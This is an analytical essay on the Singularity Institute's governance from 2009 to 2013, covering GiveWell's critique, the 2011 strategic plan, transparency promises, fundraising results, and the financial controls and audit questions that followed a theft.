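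Karnofsky thought the institute had few impressive endorsements. Supporters often mentioned Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but Karnofsky had heard both speak at the Summit, and they seemed to him to disagree with the institute. Thiel, for example, wanted innovation to go faster. He was the institute's largest donor, so he may have been paying for the conference or for ambitious technology in general. But Karnofsky left out Tallinn, who had defended the institute's work to him at length. Muehlhauser said the criticism was generally true and that the institute hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements.

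**Resistance to feedback.** Karnofsky wanted the institute to set itself tests that it could fail, because a charity working on a problem that may be decades away, unlike a company selling a product nobody wants, can be wrong for years without noticing. Its new strategic plan and monthly reports were an improvement, but he still found no clear measures of success beyond basic or vague goals such as a new website and more papers. Muehlhauser also wanted tests where they were feasible, but he thought that developing commercial products would distract the staff from their real work.

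Karnofsky thought the institute had unjustified confidence in its own rationality. He had enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on how to think, but he didn't regard them as evidence that Yudkowsky thought unusually well, any more than good essays about basketball would show that their author could play. He would have been more impressed by successful businesses, major prizes or clear innovations. He suspected that overconfidence was doing real damage, since it could lead the staff to blame their critics' reasoning instead of improving their own arguments, to hire people who already agreed with them, and to trust untested theories too much.

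Muehlhauser replied that rationality is only a weak predictor of success, and that anyone who wants success should try inheriting a billion dollars. Karnofsky thought rationality was a strong predictor among people as well off as most of the institute's supporters. They didn't need to settle this, because Muehlhauser also admitted that the staff had often overestimated their rationality and that the institute's leaders had often been "pretty irrational about organizational development."

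GiveWell thought the institute's activities didn't match its goals. The institute wanted to make AI safe, but its staff seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts, rationality training and, in Yudkowsky's case, popular books. Muehlhauser said they had been building a movement first, because a proper research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians. His estimate was consistent with what Murray's group had said about costs. His explanation gave donors a better idea of what the institute was raising money for, but someone with $1,000 to give still couldn't tell how much closer their gift would bring the institute to having such a team.

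Karnofsky compared the $118,803 stolen with the institute's 2009 budget of $541,080, which makes the loss 22 percent of the budget. He didn't think a theft that large should happen at such a small organization, and he called it "a major failure of hiring and/or internal controls." He was also dissatisfied with the institute's public explanations and asked for an official statement with as much detail as it could reasonably give.

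Muehlhauser replied that two former employees had taken the money, and that earlier in 2012 the institute had won stipulated judgments ordering them to repay all of it. A stipulated judgment is a court order that both sides have agreed to, not a criminal conviction. The institute had recovered only "several thousand dollars" by then. He didn't explain why its tax return had mentioned a single contractor.

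Karnofsky also praised many of the people at the institute, who he thought sincerely wanted to help the world and cared more about being right than about being polite. He had a generally positive impression of Muehlhauser and Helm, but they were new, so he judged the institute mainly on its record. He said people tend to overrate unproven charities because the ones they have heard of are mostly the successful ones.

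### Was money the problem?

Muehlhauser had read the essay before it appeared and allowed Karnofsky to quote his reaction. He generally agreed that the complaints were either "correct (especially re: past organizational competence)" or ones the institute had never answered clearly. Karnofsky counted this strongly in the institute's favor, because it made improvement more likely.

In the comments, Muehlhauser posted a long list of improvements since September 2011, and Yudkowsky added that all of them had required more funding than the institute had in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed. He wrote that a donor database, staff worklogs and closer monitoring of the bank accounts cost very little, and that compiling a list of the institute's research problems had taken him 16 hours. Other improvements cost less than things the institute had already paid for, such as Goertzel's AI project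 and the fellows' apartments in Berkeley.

"Money wasn't the barrier to doing many of those things," he wrote. The advice was all in *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*, and when he phoned the institute's advisors, most of them told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. As an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate, because he could see how the institute worked from the inside, but a year later he was comfortable suggesting it.

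Yudkowsky then clarified that he had known he couldn't run the institute himself, and that the people he hoped would do it hadn't succeeded either. He said donations had kept it going until it found Muehlhauser, and had let it risk paying him before anyone knew he would become director.

Both accounts can be true. The institute had enough money for basic bookkeeping for years, so money didn't make it competent. But with no spare money, it might have closed before it found a better manager. Yudkowsky also said he had read the *Dummies* book in 2000, when he was setting up the institute, so knowing the advice evidently wasn't enough. A commenter who had seen several small charities from the inside thought the story was quite normal, because in his experience they often take years to do things that look obvious afterward.

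### Why Karnofsky advised against giving

Many people told Karnofsky that nobody else was doing the institute's job, but he didn't accept this as a reason to fund it despite its weak management. He suggested that donors who cared about human extinction put their money in a donor-advised fund instead, which is an account at a public charity. Donors give the money away immediately and later recommend which organizations should receive it.

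He thought that withholding money in this way would probably serve the institute's mission better than donating, through "incentive effects alone." If donors visibly set money aside for the cause, the institute would have a reason to improve, and others would have a reason to start a better organization. He also favored withholding money because he thought the institute's approach to AI, if it had any effect, would increase the danger.

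Karnofsky tied this advice to the institute's "current financial state" but didn't discuss its latest accounts. At the end of 2011 it had reserves for about five months. If all its donors had followed his advice, it would have had to make deep cuts before the end of 2012, perhaps before it could show that it had improved. He seems to have seen this danger, because he wrote that he wouldn't take the view to its furthest extreme. He thought the case for giving the institute some money was stronger than the case for giving it as much as it already had.

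Muehlhauser made two arguments against the proposal. The first was that the charity holding a donor-advised fund doesn't have to follow the donor's wishes. Karnofsky replied that the big providers would be very unlikely to refuse, and Muehlhauser agreed after looking into it.

His second, better argument was that the institute would probably be easier to reform than to replace, because it already had donors, staff, public attention and years of experience with an unusually awkward subject. If a more effective and equally flexible group appeared, he thought the institute should close and try to move its supporters there. He also pointed out that the institute was improving quickly, and that Karnofsky himself expected more progress.

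A reader, Wei Dai, asked Karnofsky to describe an organization that would meet his standard, and to estimate how likely one was to appear within five or ten years if the institute's donors moved their money into such funds. If one was likely to appear, waiting would do little harm, but if the chance was close to zero, the money might sit unused while the institute shrank.

### How high should the standard be?

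Muehlhauser answered several of the criticisms by describing the institute's mission more broadly. He said it wasn't committed to one design for a safe AI and wanted to gather experts who could work on whatever turned out to matter, and that building a community was part of that.

Karnofsky accepted that this weakened some of his objections, but he thought it also raised the standard the institute had to meet. Donors can fairly easily check a group that promises to solve one mathematical problem, because they can see who else is working on it and whether the group delivers. If a group instead promises to do whatever reduces the risk from AI, it can count almost anything as progress. Donors then have to rely on the quality of its people, so they need stronger evidence of that quality.

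This seems right, and it explains why the two men couldn't agree on what counted as success.

Muehlhauser offered Yudkowsky's essays, his Harry Potter fan fiction and the Summit as evidence that the institute was good at attracting talented people. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but didn't think they were enough evidence. He also compared the institute with every charity that asks for donations, while Muehlhauser compared it mainly with others working to prevent human extinction, where it had very little competition.

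### One evaluator's judgment

Karnofsky's interviews are good evidence of what the institute told a donor who asked direct questions. His view of its competence depends more on his own judgment. He used only public information for the essay, didn't examine the institute's books and had never interacted with Yudkowsky. Someone else could have read the same material and given more weight to Less Wrong, or less to the lack of prizes and products. The best support for his view of the management is that Muehlhauser, who worked there, largely shared it.

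It is harder to infer bad research from bad management. One commenter wondered whether people who had ignored standard advice on running a charity might also be ignoring the basics when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Another doubted that the two were closely related. Yudkowsky said that he had never claimed to be good at managing people and that finding the right mathematical problems was a different skill. An interview about budgets can't settle this disagreement, and Karnofsky didn't claim expertise in AI.

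Readers disagreed about how much the essay had changed people's minds. When someone reposted the organizational part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*, one commenter thought it merely summed up what most people on Less Wrong already believed. Another had found it very persuasive, and a third had often heard on Less Wrong that the institute was a good place to donate. In *I was wondering—what fraction of people here agree with Holden’s advice*, a reader who already followed GiveWell's recommendations said their last donation had gone to fight malaria. These comments don't show how many donors stopped giving to the institute.

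Karnofsky had offered to read up to 50,000 words of official replies, and the institute directed him to three, totaling 13,940 words. He continued to follow its work after it changed its name. According to the transcript in MIRI (2014), he opened an October 2013 meeting with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky by saying that when he discussed the institute's strategy with friends, he often found it bad, but that he didn't really know what the institute was doing or why.

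## The 2011 strategic plan and the promises of openness

The institute published its first strategic plan on 26 August 2011. By the time Karnofsky met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky in October 2013, it had been trying to explain itself in public for more than two years.

Muehlhauser began the plan as one of his first projects as an intern. He researched how to write one, looked up the plans of similar organizations, met with every staff member, and kept revising until everyone could support the text. He spent over 100 hours on it, and other people spent dozens more, before the board approved it, and he said afterward that he had quickly learned why so few organizations do this kind of thing.

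### Three strategies and two levels of funding

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) opens with a letter from Vassar, who was still president, and sorts the institute's aims into three strategies. One was research, which meant identifying the problems that stood in the way of a safe AI, finding people to solve them, and estimating the size of the risk. Another was to attract people and money through the Summit, Less Wrong, volunteers, grants and the press. The last was to improve the institute itself.

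The plan also covers what the institute would do at two levels of funding. If donations stayed the same, it would redesign its website, invite four to eight more research associates and expand its volunteer program. Yudkowsky would finish his books and return to AI research, and the Summit could grow without extra money. If donations rose by $500,000 and stayed there, the institute would also:

- hire two more full-time researchers
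- run a two-week summer program for young people with exceptional results in mathematics or computing contests
- offer large prizes for solving important problems
- host professors on sabbatical
- hold workshops, perhaps with other organizations

This was a much better answer to Karnofsky's February question than the one he got at the time. But $500,000 was more than half of the institute's 2010 income, and the plan includes no prices and no account of what the first $50,000 would buy. Two researchers on Yudkowsky's salary would have cost about $160,000, so most of the new money would have gone to the other four items, and donors could only guess how it would be divided among them.

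### Which promises could donors check?

The institute based most of its transparency promises on the guidelines of Charity Navigator, a website that rates US charities. The table combines these with the plan's other promises about donors, staff and finances.

| Promise | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Publish tax returns and other management documents | Yes |
| Publish audited accounts | Yes |
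| Publish policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowers, record-keeping, officers' pay and privacy | Yes |
| List the board members online | Yes |
| Advertise job openings | Yes |
| Grow to five independent board members | Mostly |
| Keep a public list of donors up to date | Mostly |
| Communicate more regularly with donors | Donors could |
| Earn a better safe return on reserves | Partly, from the tax returns |
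| Keep the donor database up to date | No |
| Secure lines of credit | No |
| Give new staff and visiting fellows a proper orientation | No |
| Give all staff job descriptions and goals with dates | No |
| Have staff keep work logs for executives and the board | No |

Only the promise about board members includes a number, and none of the promises has a deadline, although the institute wanted its employees to have goals with dates. It named four priorities for 2011–2012 (research, outreach and fundraising, a more effective organization, and the Summit), but these are so broad that almost any year's work would satisfy them.

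The promises that outsiders could check most easily are to put something on a website. That is useful, but a whistleblower policy is very easy to publish and doesn't show whether anyone would feel safe using it. An audit would have been far more useful. But the plan's wording, "audited financial documents prepared by an independent accountant", confuses preparing accounts with auditing them, so a donor couldn't be certain which to expect.

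The plan doesn't mention the theft. It also doesn't specify who would approve payments or read the bank statements, although donors had been asking about this in the spring.

The strategic plan is more candid about cash. The institute wanted lines of credit because it had "recurring cash-flow pinches" when it needed to pay staff or rent event spaces. These shortages aren't apparent from the 2010 tax return, which shows a balance equal to about eight months' spending. Perhaps the Summit required large payments before the ticket money came in, or some of the balance wasn't in cash.

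### Readers' objections to the plan

Most of the comments under *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), the Less Wrong post that announced the plan, were friendly. The institute wanted another organization to take over its rationality training so that it could concentrate on AI. This decision, which the plan doesn't fully explain, drew the most substantial criticism. A reader asked why the same reasoning didn't apply to the Summit, and warned that suspicious people might attribute the difference to internal politics.

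Other readers defended the choice. One pointed out that people give to the institute because of AI, while many who like clear thinking regard the Singularity as a fringe belief, so each cause might embarrass the other. Another speculated that rationality training could one day support itself in every major city, and would then take up all the institute's attention. Someone at the institute replied that it might eventually separate the Summit too, but that the training came first.

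The reader who had raised the issue was still dissatisfied, because they had never proposed giving up the Summit. They wanted the plan itself to answer an obvious question it had left open. The complaint was fair. The plan does give reasons for keeping the Summit, which spread the institute's message, raised money and sometimes brought in researchers. But it also describes the rationality community as a critical source of money and talent, so a donor could have argued for keeping the training for nearly the same reasons.

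The same reader doubted that large prizes would work, arguing that mathematically minded people often respond more to a good problem than to cash. Most of the work, in this reader's view, was stating the problem precisely enough for strangers to work on it, which the institute could do without another $500,000. The reply was that Yudkowsky and others were already working on it, though another commenter thought that stating the problems might be the hardest part.

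A third suggestion was to debate the institute's best critics in public, starting with Karnofsky. The institute answered that it had an internal list of papers that would deal with many of the objections, and that it didn't want to be sidetracked into responding to every critic. Karnofsky published his essay less than nine months later, and Muehlhauser then spent a good deal of time responding.

One donor's comment is the clearest evidence that the plan brought in any money. The donor had given $500 in January and had decided not to give again that summer, partly because of the GiveWell interview, but gave another $500 because of the plan's promises about transparency, efficiency and working with other groups.

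### Questions for the new director

On 7 November 2011, within hours of becoming executive director, Muehlhauser invited readers of Less Wrong to ask him questions. They had a week to post questions and vote on them. He would generally answer the most popular ones on video, but he reserved the right to skip some. He preferred questions about the organization to technical ones about research.

People first complained about the video format. Yudkowsky had done something similar two years earlier, in 30 separate clips, and several readers begged for text they could search and quote. Muehlhauser recorded a video anyway and posted it on 10 December with a transcript.

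In it, Muehlhauser answered nine questions on subjects such as staff turnover, publishing in academic journals, and what would make the institute rethink its purpose. Only one was directly about money, and his answer was not much help to someone deciding whether to donate $100. The questioner asked what the institute would do with various amounts, such as $10 million or $100 million. Muehlhauser took the larger figure and said he would try to persuade the world's top mathematicians, AI researchers, physicists and philosophers one by one, then pay those who agreed to work in the same building.

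Muehlhauser left out several questions that matter more for judging a charity. One reader asked how the institute measured progress toward its goal. Another asked what structures, as opposed to good intentions, would make it trustworthy enough for such an ambitious task. A third thought donations were unreliable and asked whether the institute planned to start more businesses like the Summit. Muehlhauser said the format took more work than people might think.

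Muehlhauser answered the second, shorter session in writing in early January 2012. When a reader asked what the institute actually did, he called this his biggest concern and agreed that donors had too little to look at. They saw the Summit, a few papers a year, some web pages and blog posts, and a couple of training camps, while much of the staff's work went into unfinished books, unpublished research and private conversations. He blamed the institute's choice of projects and promised more work that people could see.

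When asked about the budget, he estimated that ten top researchers would cost tens of millions of dollars over a decade. He expected the work leading up to that point, including the Summit, Less Wrong and early papers, to cost between $500,000 and $3 million a year. The institute's spending in 2011 was already within that range. He said more money would bring more progress, but he did not say how much more.

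### Board minutes and camp statistics

In November, a reader asked whether there was any reason not to publish the minutes of the institute's board meetings. The video didn't cover this, but someone replied for the institute in the comments. One reason they gave was that staff would have to either spend a lot of time explaining the logic of each decision or face waves of criticism for decisions that looked arbitrary.

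A follow-up comment replied that if outsiders lacked the reasoning behind the decisions, the institute should spend more time explaining it, with or without minutes. The commenter suspected that the staff overestimated how hard this would be, and compared it to Yudkowsky's earlier reluctance to publish his ideas on decision theory because they would take too long to write up. When people on Less Wrong discussed decision theory openly, they made progress, and some became research associates.

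Another commenter doubted that minutes were worth having, arguing that board members who know the public will read them settle everything important in private beforehand and then hold a meeting that sounds good. The commenter preferred regular reports, financial information and question sessions. That seems right for most purposes, although even dull minutes would have shown whether the board discussed the bank accounts.

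The request for data on the rationality camps was more modest and harder to refuse. In its summer 2011 appeal, the institute had described its first "minicamp" as "wildly successful". A skeptical reader said the only evidence for this was the institute's word and a few participants' accounts, and asked how anyone would find out if the camp had failed. By December the institute still hadn't satisfied its critics. A commenter under the video answers summarized its excuses: compiling statistics would take too long, and when people offered to have a volunteer do it, the data were private and anonymizing them would also take too long.

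That summary is hostile, but the underlying complaint was reasonable. The institute wanted a new organization to offer training modeled on these camps, so donors had a clear interest in knowing whether the camps worked. The camps were also among the few activities the institute could evaluate without revealing sensitive research. Another commenter drew the useful conclusion that an organization that must keep some of its work secret can build trust by being especially rigorous about the rest.

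MIRI's *Summer Challenge* (2012), an appeal for donations published that July, reported that participants in a May retreat gave an average answer of 9.4 out of 10 to the question "Are you glad you came?" This was a different event from the one the skeptic had asked about, and people who have just given up several days for a retreat tend to be glad they did. The score isn't evidence that they reasoned any better afterward. The appeal also mentions a one-year randomized study comparing participants in a June camp with a control group. That was the right way to find out, but the results weren't available to donors that summer.

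### Monthly reports and appeals for money

The first monthly report came out in January 2012. In MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012), Muehlhauser quoted a comment he often heard from supporters, who thought the institute had very smart people but were "in the dark" about what those people were doing. He admitted this was the institute's fault.

The report describes a new donor database that imported records automatically from PayPal and Google Checkout, which should have spared Anissimov from sorting them by eye again. According to the report, he had also written personal thank-you notes to hundreds of past donors, and the institute had sent Reinhart its 2010 tax return for the update he had promised and begun work on an annual report.

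Donors learned a lot from these reports about how the staff spent their time but almost nothing about what it cost. The next one, MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, January 2012* (2012), reports that the staff's opinions about strategy were "more unified" after dozens of hours of discussion, but doesn't include those opinions.

Both reports also omit Singularity University's interest in buying the Summit, which would have interested the reader who had asked about the conference. Singularity University first approached the institute in late 2011, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). The December report instead describes plans to take the Summit to "the next level" and perhaps hold another one in Europe. The omission shows how much a regular and friendly report can leave out, although people negotiating a sale usually have good reasons to keep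 quiet.

The public list of donors was older than the plan. MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011) announced it in January 2011 as a page where donors could share their names and locations and explain why they gave. The page was mainly a way of thanking people, though Reinhart also got his list of 2010 donors from it.

The appeals for money became more informative over time. In the winter of 2011 the institute asked for $100,000 for a new website, research papers and a bigger Summit. Its July 2012 appeal listed eleven things it had done since the plan came out and gave the matching section number for each, so readers could compare what it had promised with what it said it had done. Donors could also earmark their gifts for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a new rationality training organization. Brandon Reinhart was one of the four people who provided the matching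 funds.

Muehlhauser gave a much franker account on Less Wrong in *SI’s Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012), where he wrote that the institute had been "in pretty bad shape" when he and Helm arrived and that several problems remained. One donor had failed to pay a $46,000 pledge despite repeated reminders. Muehlhauser also thought it was hard to raise money for reforming an organization, because the work took time and sometimes cost a lot but didn't excite donors.

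The post also included the schedule that the strategic plan lacked. CFAR would take over the rationality work before January 2013, and Yudkowsky would write up the open research problems by the same date. The institute would start hiring one or two people in September 2012 to turn his ideas into technical papers, start approaching mathematicians in about April 2013, and start hiring more researchers in about September of that year. Muehlhauser said he already knew people who could write the papers and wanted to, but the institute didn't have the cash to pay them. For almost a year and a half, people had been asking what more money would buy, and this was a specific answer.

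### Does openness pay?

In a 2010 argument on Less Wrong, a critic of the institute said that transparency was worth the cost. Someone asked how much the critic would donate to cover it, since it is always easy to spend other people's money.

Based on the strategic plan, 100 hours of work at Salamon's salary of $36,000 a year would cost about $1,800. Four donors like the one who gave an extra $500 would have paid for Muehlhauser's share. The loss of research time probably mattered more, since the same few people could have been writing papers.

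Muehlhauser was more worried about another kind of cost. In July 2012, in the comments under his reply to Karnofsky, he described two models of how donors respond to detail. In the first, a detailed explanation shows them what a charity can do with their money, so they value their gift more and give more. The second model is gloomier:

1. People give mainly because they feel good about a charity.
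2. Once they understand its mission well enough to donate, more information can't make them feel much better about it.
3. Each statement they disagree with makes them feel worse, and the total number of such statements matters more than the proportion.
4. A charity that explains itself in detail produces more of these statements than one that repeats the same few points in a newsletter.

He feared the second was closer to the truth. His example was Scott Adams, the creator of the comic strip *Dilbert*, who had cut back on blogging. Adams found that even after nine popular posts, one post a reader disliked was enough to make them give up on *Dilbert* altogether.

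Some of the replies supported him. One reader thought less of the institute because of a single bad argument in Yudkowsky's response to Karnofsky. But another was much more inclined to support the institute after reading Muehlhauser's reply, and a third suggested that people might warm to an organization because it talks to its critics, before they read what it says. This had happened on a small scale the previous December. A commenter had complained at length that Muehlhauser kept saying "at Singularity Institute" without "the", which sounded like a scam. When Muehlhauser accepted the point, a reader donated $50 to reward him for changing his mind so quickly.

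The best objection was that even the first model doesn't guarantee more donations, because the effect of an honest explanation depends on the truth and on what donors believed before. Reinhart had expected the institute to be losing money, found that it wasn't, and gave more. Someone who had assumed it was well run would have had the opposite experience reading Muehlhauser's account of its "bad shape".

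Saying less also raised a problem of principle. A commenter pointed out that a charity interested only in money could use many tricks, and that this would be one of the milder ones. But the institute was trying to make people more rational, so it would be hypocritical to raise funds in a way that worked only if people were irrational.

Both models probably describe some donors, but the largest donors didn't depend on public documents. Tallinn could spend days asking questions in person, and Thiel could presumably have done the same. Reports and question sessions mattered mostly to smaller donors.

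Small donors mattered to the institute beyond the money they gave, because to remain a public charity it had to receive at least 10 percent of its support, and preferably a third, from the public. As the institute explained the rule to supporters, anything an individual gave beyond 2 percent of its total support over four years didn't count toward that share. If it received $2 million over that period and one person gave $500,000 of it, only $40,000 of that gift counted as public support. The institute therefore needed many small donors to be able to accept money from a few big ones, and it once warned that it was running short of public support.

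### Five fundraisers

If openness strongly affected donations, the effect might show up in the institute's fundraisers. In four of the five, wealthier supporters promised to match other donors' gifts up to the target, so the institute received twice the amount shown.

| Fundraiser | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2010–11 | $125,000 | Met by 20 January 2011 |
| Summer 2011 | $125,000 | Met on 29 August, two days early |
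| Winter 2011–12, apparently without matching | $100,000 | $143,049 by 20 February, a month after the first deadline |
| Summer 2012 | $150,000 | Met on 29 July, two days early |
| Winter 2012–13 | $115,000 | Met by 20 January 2013, 15 days after the first deadline |

Donors gave $125,000 in the one drive that ended before the plan and slightly more, an average of about $136,000, in the three that began after it. Donations don't appear to have collapsed, so the more pessimistic model can't have been true of most donors unless something else made up for the loss.

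The totals are also a poor measure of donors' enthusiasm. People have less reason to give once the matching money runs out, so a successful drive tends to end close to the target the institute chose. The institute also extended the deadline in both later winters. MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) promised matching until 5 January, but MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013) counts donations up to 20 January.

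The summer of 2011 at first looks like the best case for openness. MIRI's *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success!* (2011) shows that the institute reached its fundraising target three days after it published the plan. In the comments under *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success* (2011), a donor remembered that the total had been below $30,000 about two weeks earlier, so roughly $95,000 must have arrived in that time.

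However, the same donor wondered whether the surge was related to Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, since Yudkowsky had announced when new chapters would appear. Muehlhauser later credited the story with perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money raised that summer, which would be $25,000 to $31,000 of what donors gave. The institute had also invited people to donate specifically to help it hire Muehlhauser. Many people also wait for a deadline before giving. About half of the money in the following winter's drive came in during its last 15 days, when there was no new plan to explain it.

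The summer 2012 drive is just as hard to interpret. Two months after Karnofsky advised donors not to give, they met the highest of the five targets. One donor gave twice as much as in earlier drives because the institute seemed to be maturing and had responded well to Karnofsky's criticism. But another gave $6,000 after a week at a CFAR camp and earmarked it for CFAR.

Comments like these are weak evidence because people who stop giving seldom explain why. One reader told Muehlhauser that even supporters could mislead him, because he found the new openness encouraging but mostly commented on what was still wrong. Muehlhauser agreed that the effect was very hard to measure. The institute could have tested it by sending detailed reports to a random half of its small donors and a short newsletter to the rest, then counting how many in each group gave again.

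## Changes to the board and financial controls, and what later records show

Regular reports could make donors trust the institute, but preventing theft required someone to check its bank account. The institute arranged this gradually between December 2009 and the summer of 2012, and outsiders learned about it mostly from comments on Less Wrong.

Muehlhauser posted the fullest list of changes in May 2012, under Karnofsky's essay. He compared the institute before September 2011, when he and Helm joined the payroll, with the institute in spring 2012. He also listed some earlier improvements and gave Willey most of the credit for them. A 2011 comment under *SIAI* describes the board's part. Where the table has "by" before a date, the change may have happened earlier.

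| Date | Change | Weakness it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Willey becomes chief compliance officer | Nobody had the job of checking |
| February 2010 | The board starts meeting every month | Directors had no regular occasion to ask about money |
| December 2010 | Willey starts compiling monthly financial reports | Directors lacked up-to-date figures |
| By about May 2011 | Directors can watch the bank accounts online and review transactions every month | One contractor had sole access |
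| By about May 2011 | Three major recent donors sit on a board of five | Staff and board were too close |
| November 2011 | Muehlhauser becomes executive director | Nobody supervised staff and projects closely |
| Late 2011 | Vassar gives up his salary | A paid president sat on the board that oversaw him |
| By May 2012 | The institute consolidates its bank accounts, and three or four people check them regularly | Payments could go unnoticed in scattered accounts |
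| By May 2012 | Staff track the costs of major projects and send the board a summary | Few people knew what a project cost |

### What the checks could catch

Giving the directors online access to the bank account was probably the most useful change, because it let them see the bank's own records, and it cost nothing. The monthly review also mattered, because people seldom check a bank account without a specific reason.

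Consolidating the accounts made the review easier. Suppose a charity has five accounts and its directors watch only the main one. A $4,000 transfer to a second account looks routine, and nobody sees the money leave that second account. With a single account, every payment appears where the directors are looking. Having three or four people check it has a drawback, though, because each may assume that someone else looked that week.

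The donors on the board had reason to care how the money was handled, since they had recently given some of it, and they could outvote Vassar and Yudkowsky. But people who have just given a charity a large sum usually trust its staff, and trust in staff had contributed to the problem in 2009.

After Vassar left the payroll, Yudkowsky was the only salaried member of that board. The change also saved about $60,000 a year, based on the figure the staff had given Karnofsky. Vassar remained a director. MIRI wrote in January 2013 that he had resigned as chief executive more than a year earlier to join a company called Panacea Research.

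Muehlhauser's before-and-after list overstates the contrast. He presented monitoring bank accounts as an improvement made since September 2011, but the directors were already reviewing transactions by spring 2011. He also dated the theft to 2010, though it happened in 2009. Below the list, he did say that things had been improving before he came, and that the list showed an institute "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function."

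The 2011 commenter seemed well informed about the board but admitted not knowing all the details of the financial controls. Neither comment specifies who could still make a payment alone.

### A second person for large payments

A reader of Muehlhauser's list asked whether the institute should also require two people for large movements of money, perhaps above $5,000 or $10,000. Such a rule can stop a theft before the money is paid, while monthly reviews and financial reports help a charity notice one afterward.

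A thief can get around such a rule by keeping each payment just under the limit. To take $118,803, the contractor would have needed at least 24 payments with a $5,000 limit, or at least 12 with a $10,000 limit. But a director might notice a long run of $4,999 payments in a monthly review, so each control makes the other harder to evade.

The rule for payments of $5,000 or more would have taken little time to follow. The institute's 2009 budget of $541,080 could cover at most 108 such payments, or about two a week, and the real number must have been much lower because the institute also had small bills.

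Muehlhauser later said that two former employees had taken the money. If they worked together, a rule that let any two staff members approve a payment might not have stopped them. A director would have been a safer second approver, especially one of the donors, who didn't work in the office.

### Why did it take so long?

Yudkowsky had said the improvements needed more money than the institute had in earlier years. Muehlhauser thought most of them were cheap and that any handbook for charities recommended them. When Muehlhauser challenged him, Yudkowsky listed what cost money: Willey, Muehlhauser, Helm, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), and "trying things until something worked."

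Muehlhauser wasn't satisfied, and wrote that many of the improvements hadn't needed someone like Willey or Helm, or even him. He had no management experience and had hesitated to become director. He had dealt with almost every problem by reading what the experts recommended, asking people who had already solved it, and doing what they said. As he understood it, the institute had mostly never made such plans, a failure he called "a gap in general rationality." However, someone had insisted on some monitoring of the funds after the theft and had made a half-hearted attempt at a donor database.

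Directors rarely write this about their own employer, particularly one that taught rationality. Readers asked whether he was allowed to. He answered that nobody at the latest board meeting had fired, reprimanded or even questioned him about it. Readers took this as a sign of openness, and it probably was, but a board that asks few questions would have reacted the same way.

He later wrote, after talking to Yudkowsky, that several decisions he had thought were avoidable mistakes now looked like mistakes that were harder to foresee, or not like mistakes at all.

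Another commenter, who seemed to have inside knowledge of the fellows program, described people who had tried to learn but picked the wrong subjects. While managing the program, Anna Salamon read *For Dummies* books on management and personal productivity because she thought she lacked those skills. It didn't occur to her that she might also need one on running a charity. Vassar relied on his business experience and was close to burnout. People who might have noticed the problems were too tired to learn how to solve them, and hoped that someone better suited would.

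According to the same commenter, the staff had also started several strategic plans, spending between 400 and 1,800 hours on them in total, and dropped each one when it was taking too long to finish. Muehlhauser spent just over 100 hours on the plan that the board approved. The earlier work gave the staff a shared understanding of their options, but it didn't produce a finished plan that donors could read.

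The commenter says the institute shared an accountant with two other nonprofits, at a cost of about $33,000 a year. People informally expected the accountant to watch for missing money and report it, but no warning came. The institute's spending on accounting hadn't protected it. An informal expectation is a poor substitute for a control, because the person may not know about it and nobody notices when the check doesn't happen.

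The commenter added that the fellows program was meant partly to find better managers to replace the existing ones. A second insider doubted this. The program's points system rewarded conference papers and popularity on Less Wrong, and the only administrative work that earned points was cleaning the house and giving people rides. When the second insider offered to help run the institute, they were told they were "too competent" and should start another business instead.

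Yudkowsky's point about people fits the evidence better than a simple shortage of money does. The institute ended 2010 with a surplus of $270,229, enough to pay that accountant for eight years, yet it was still looking for a bookkeeper in July 2012. The improvements came first with Willey and then with Muehlhauser, both of whom had started as interns. The institute seems to have lacked someone who treated administration as important work, and for years it didn't know to look for such a person.

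The commenter who found such delays normal had seen them at the Wikimedia Foundation, a music industry association in Western Australia, and Wikimedia UK, whose first version shut down before it became competent. These three examples come from one person's experience and don't explain why such delays happen, but they make it less likely that the institute was unusually foolish.

Another reader came closer to an explanation, arguing that most charities started by people who don't know what they are doing soon close because they don't find a donor like Peter Thiel to support them. A business with the same habits, on this view, would run out of customers. If this is right, the large donations saved the institute but also let it put off learning how to run an office.

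### The audit question

In July 2012 a reader told a friend, who was studying accounting and finance, about the theft. The friend first asked whether an outside accountant audited the institute's statements. They searched online and found no sign of an audit, and the friend said he would never donate to a charity without one.

The reader passed this on in the comments under *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*. Muehlhauser answered that an outside accountant already prepared the tax returns, but the books needed work before anyone could audit them. He was hiring a bookkeeper to do that work, and had interviewed one candidate and was arranging to meet two more.

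Two and a half years after discovering the theft, the institute still didn't have accounts that an auditor could sign. That is more worrying than the lack of an audit, which was normal for a charity of this size. According to Muehlhauser's list from May, the institute had ignored its accountant's recommendations before September 2011.

He said that all this depended on donations, and offered to let donors earmark money for a "CPA audit", an audit by a certified public accountant. He said he would personally make sure that this money went only to the audit or to the bookkeeper who would prepare for it.

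One reader advised donors never to earmark gifts, arguing that it makes extra work for the charity and that donors who don't trust the staff to choose how to spend the money shouldn't give at all. This advice is sensible for most purposes, but it works less well for gifts meant to fund an audit, because an audit helps donors decide whether to trust the staff.

The friend had also suggested that one of the four biggest accounting firms might do the audit for free, as a tax write-off. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can deduct the value of donated services, and Muehlhauser found an IRS publication that confirmed it. Deloitte offered free work, but only to charities that already had a relationship with the firm. Muehlhauser said the search for a free audit was around number 27 on his "urgent to-do list."

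#### The $2 million threshold

Yudkowsky wrote that outside accounting was expensive and that "the IRS standard" was to start once donations reached $2 million a year. Justia's *2011 California Code* (2011) confirms that the $2 million threshold came from California law, not the IRS. It applied to gross revenue.

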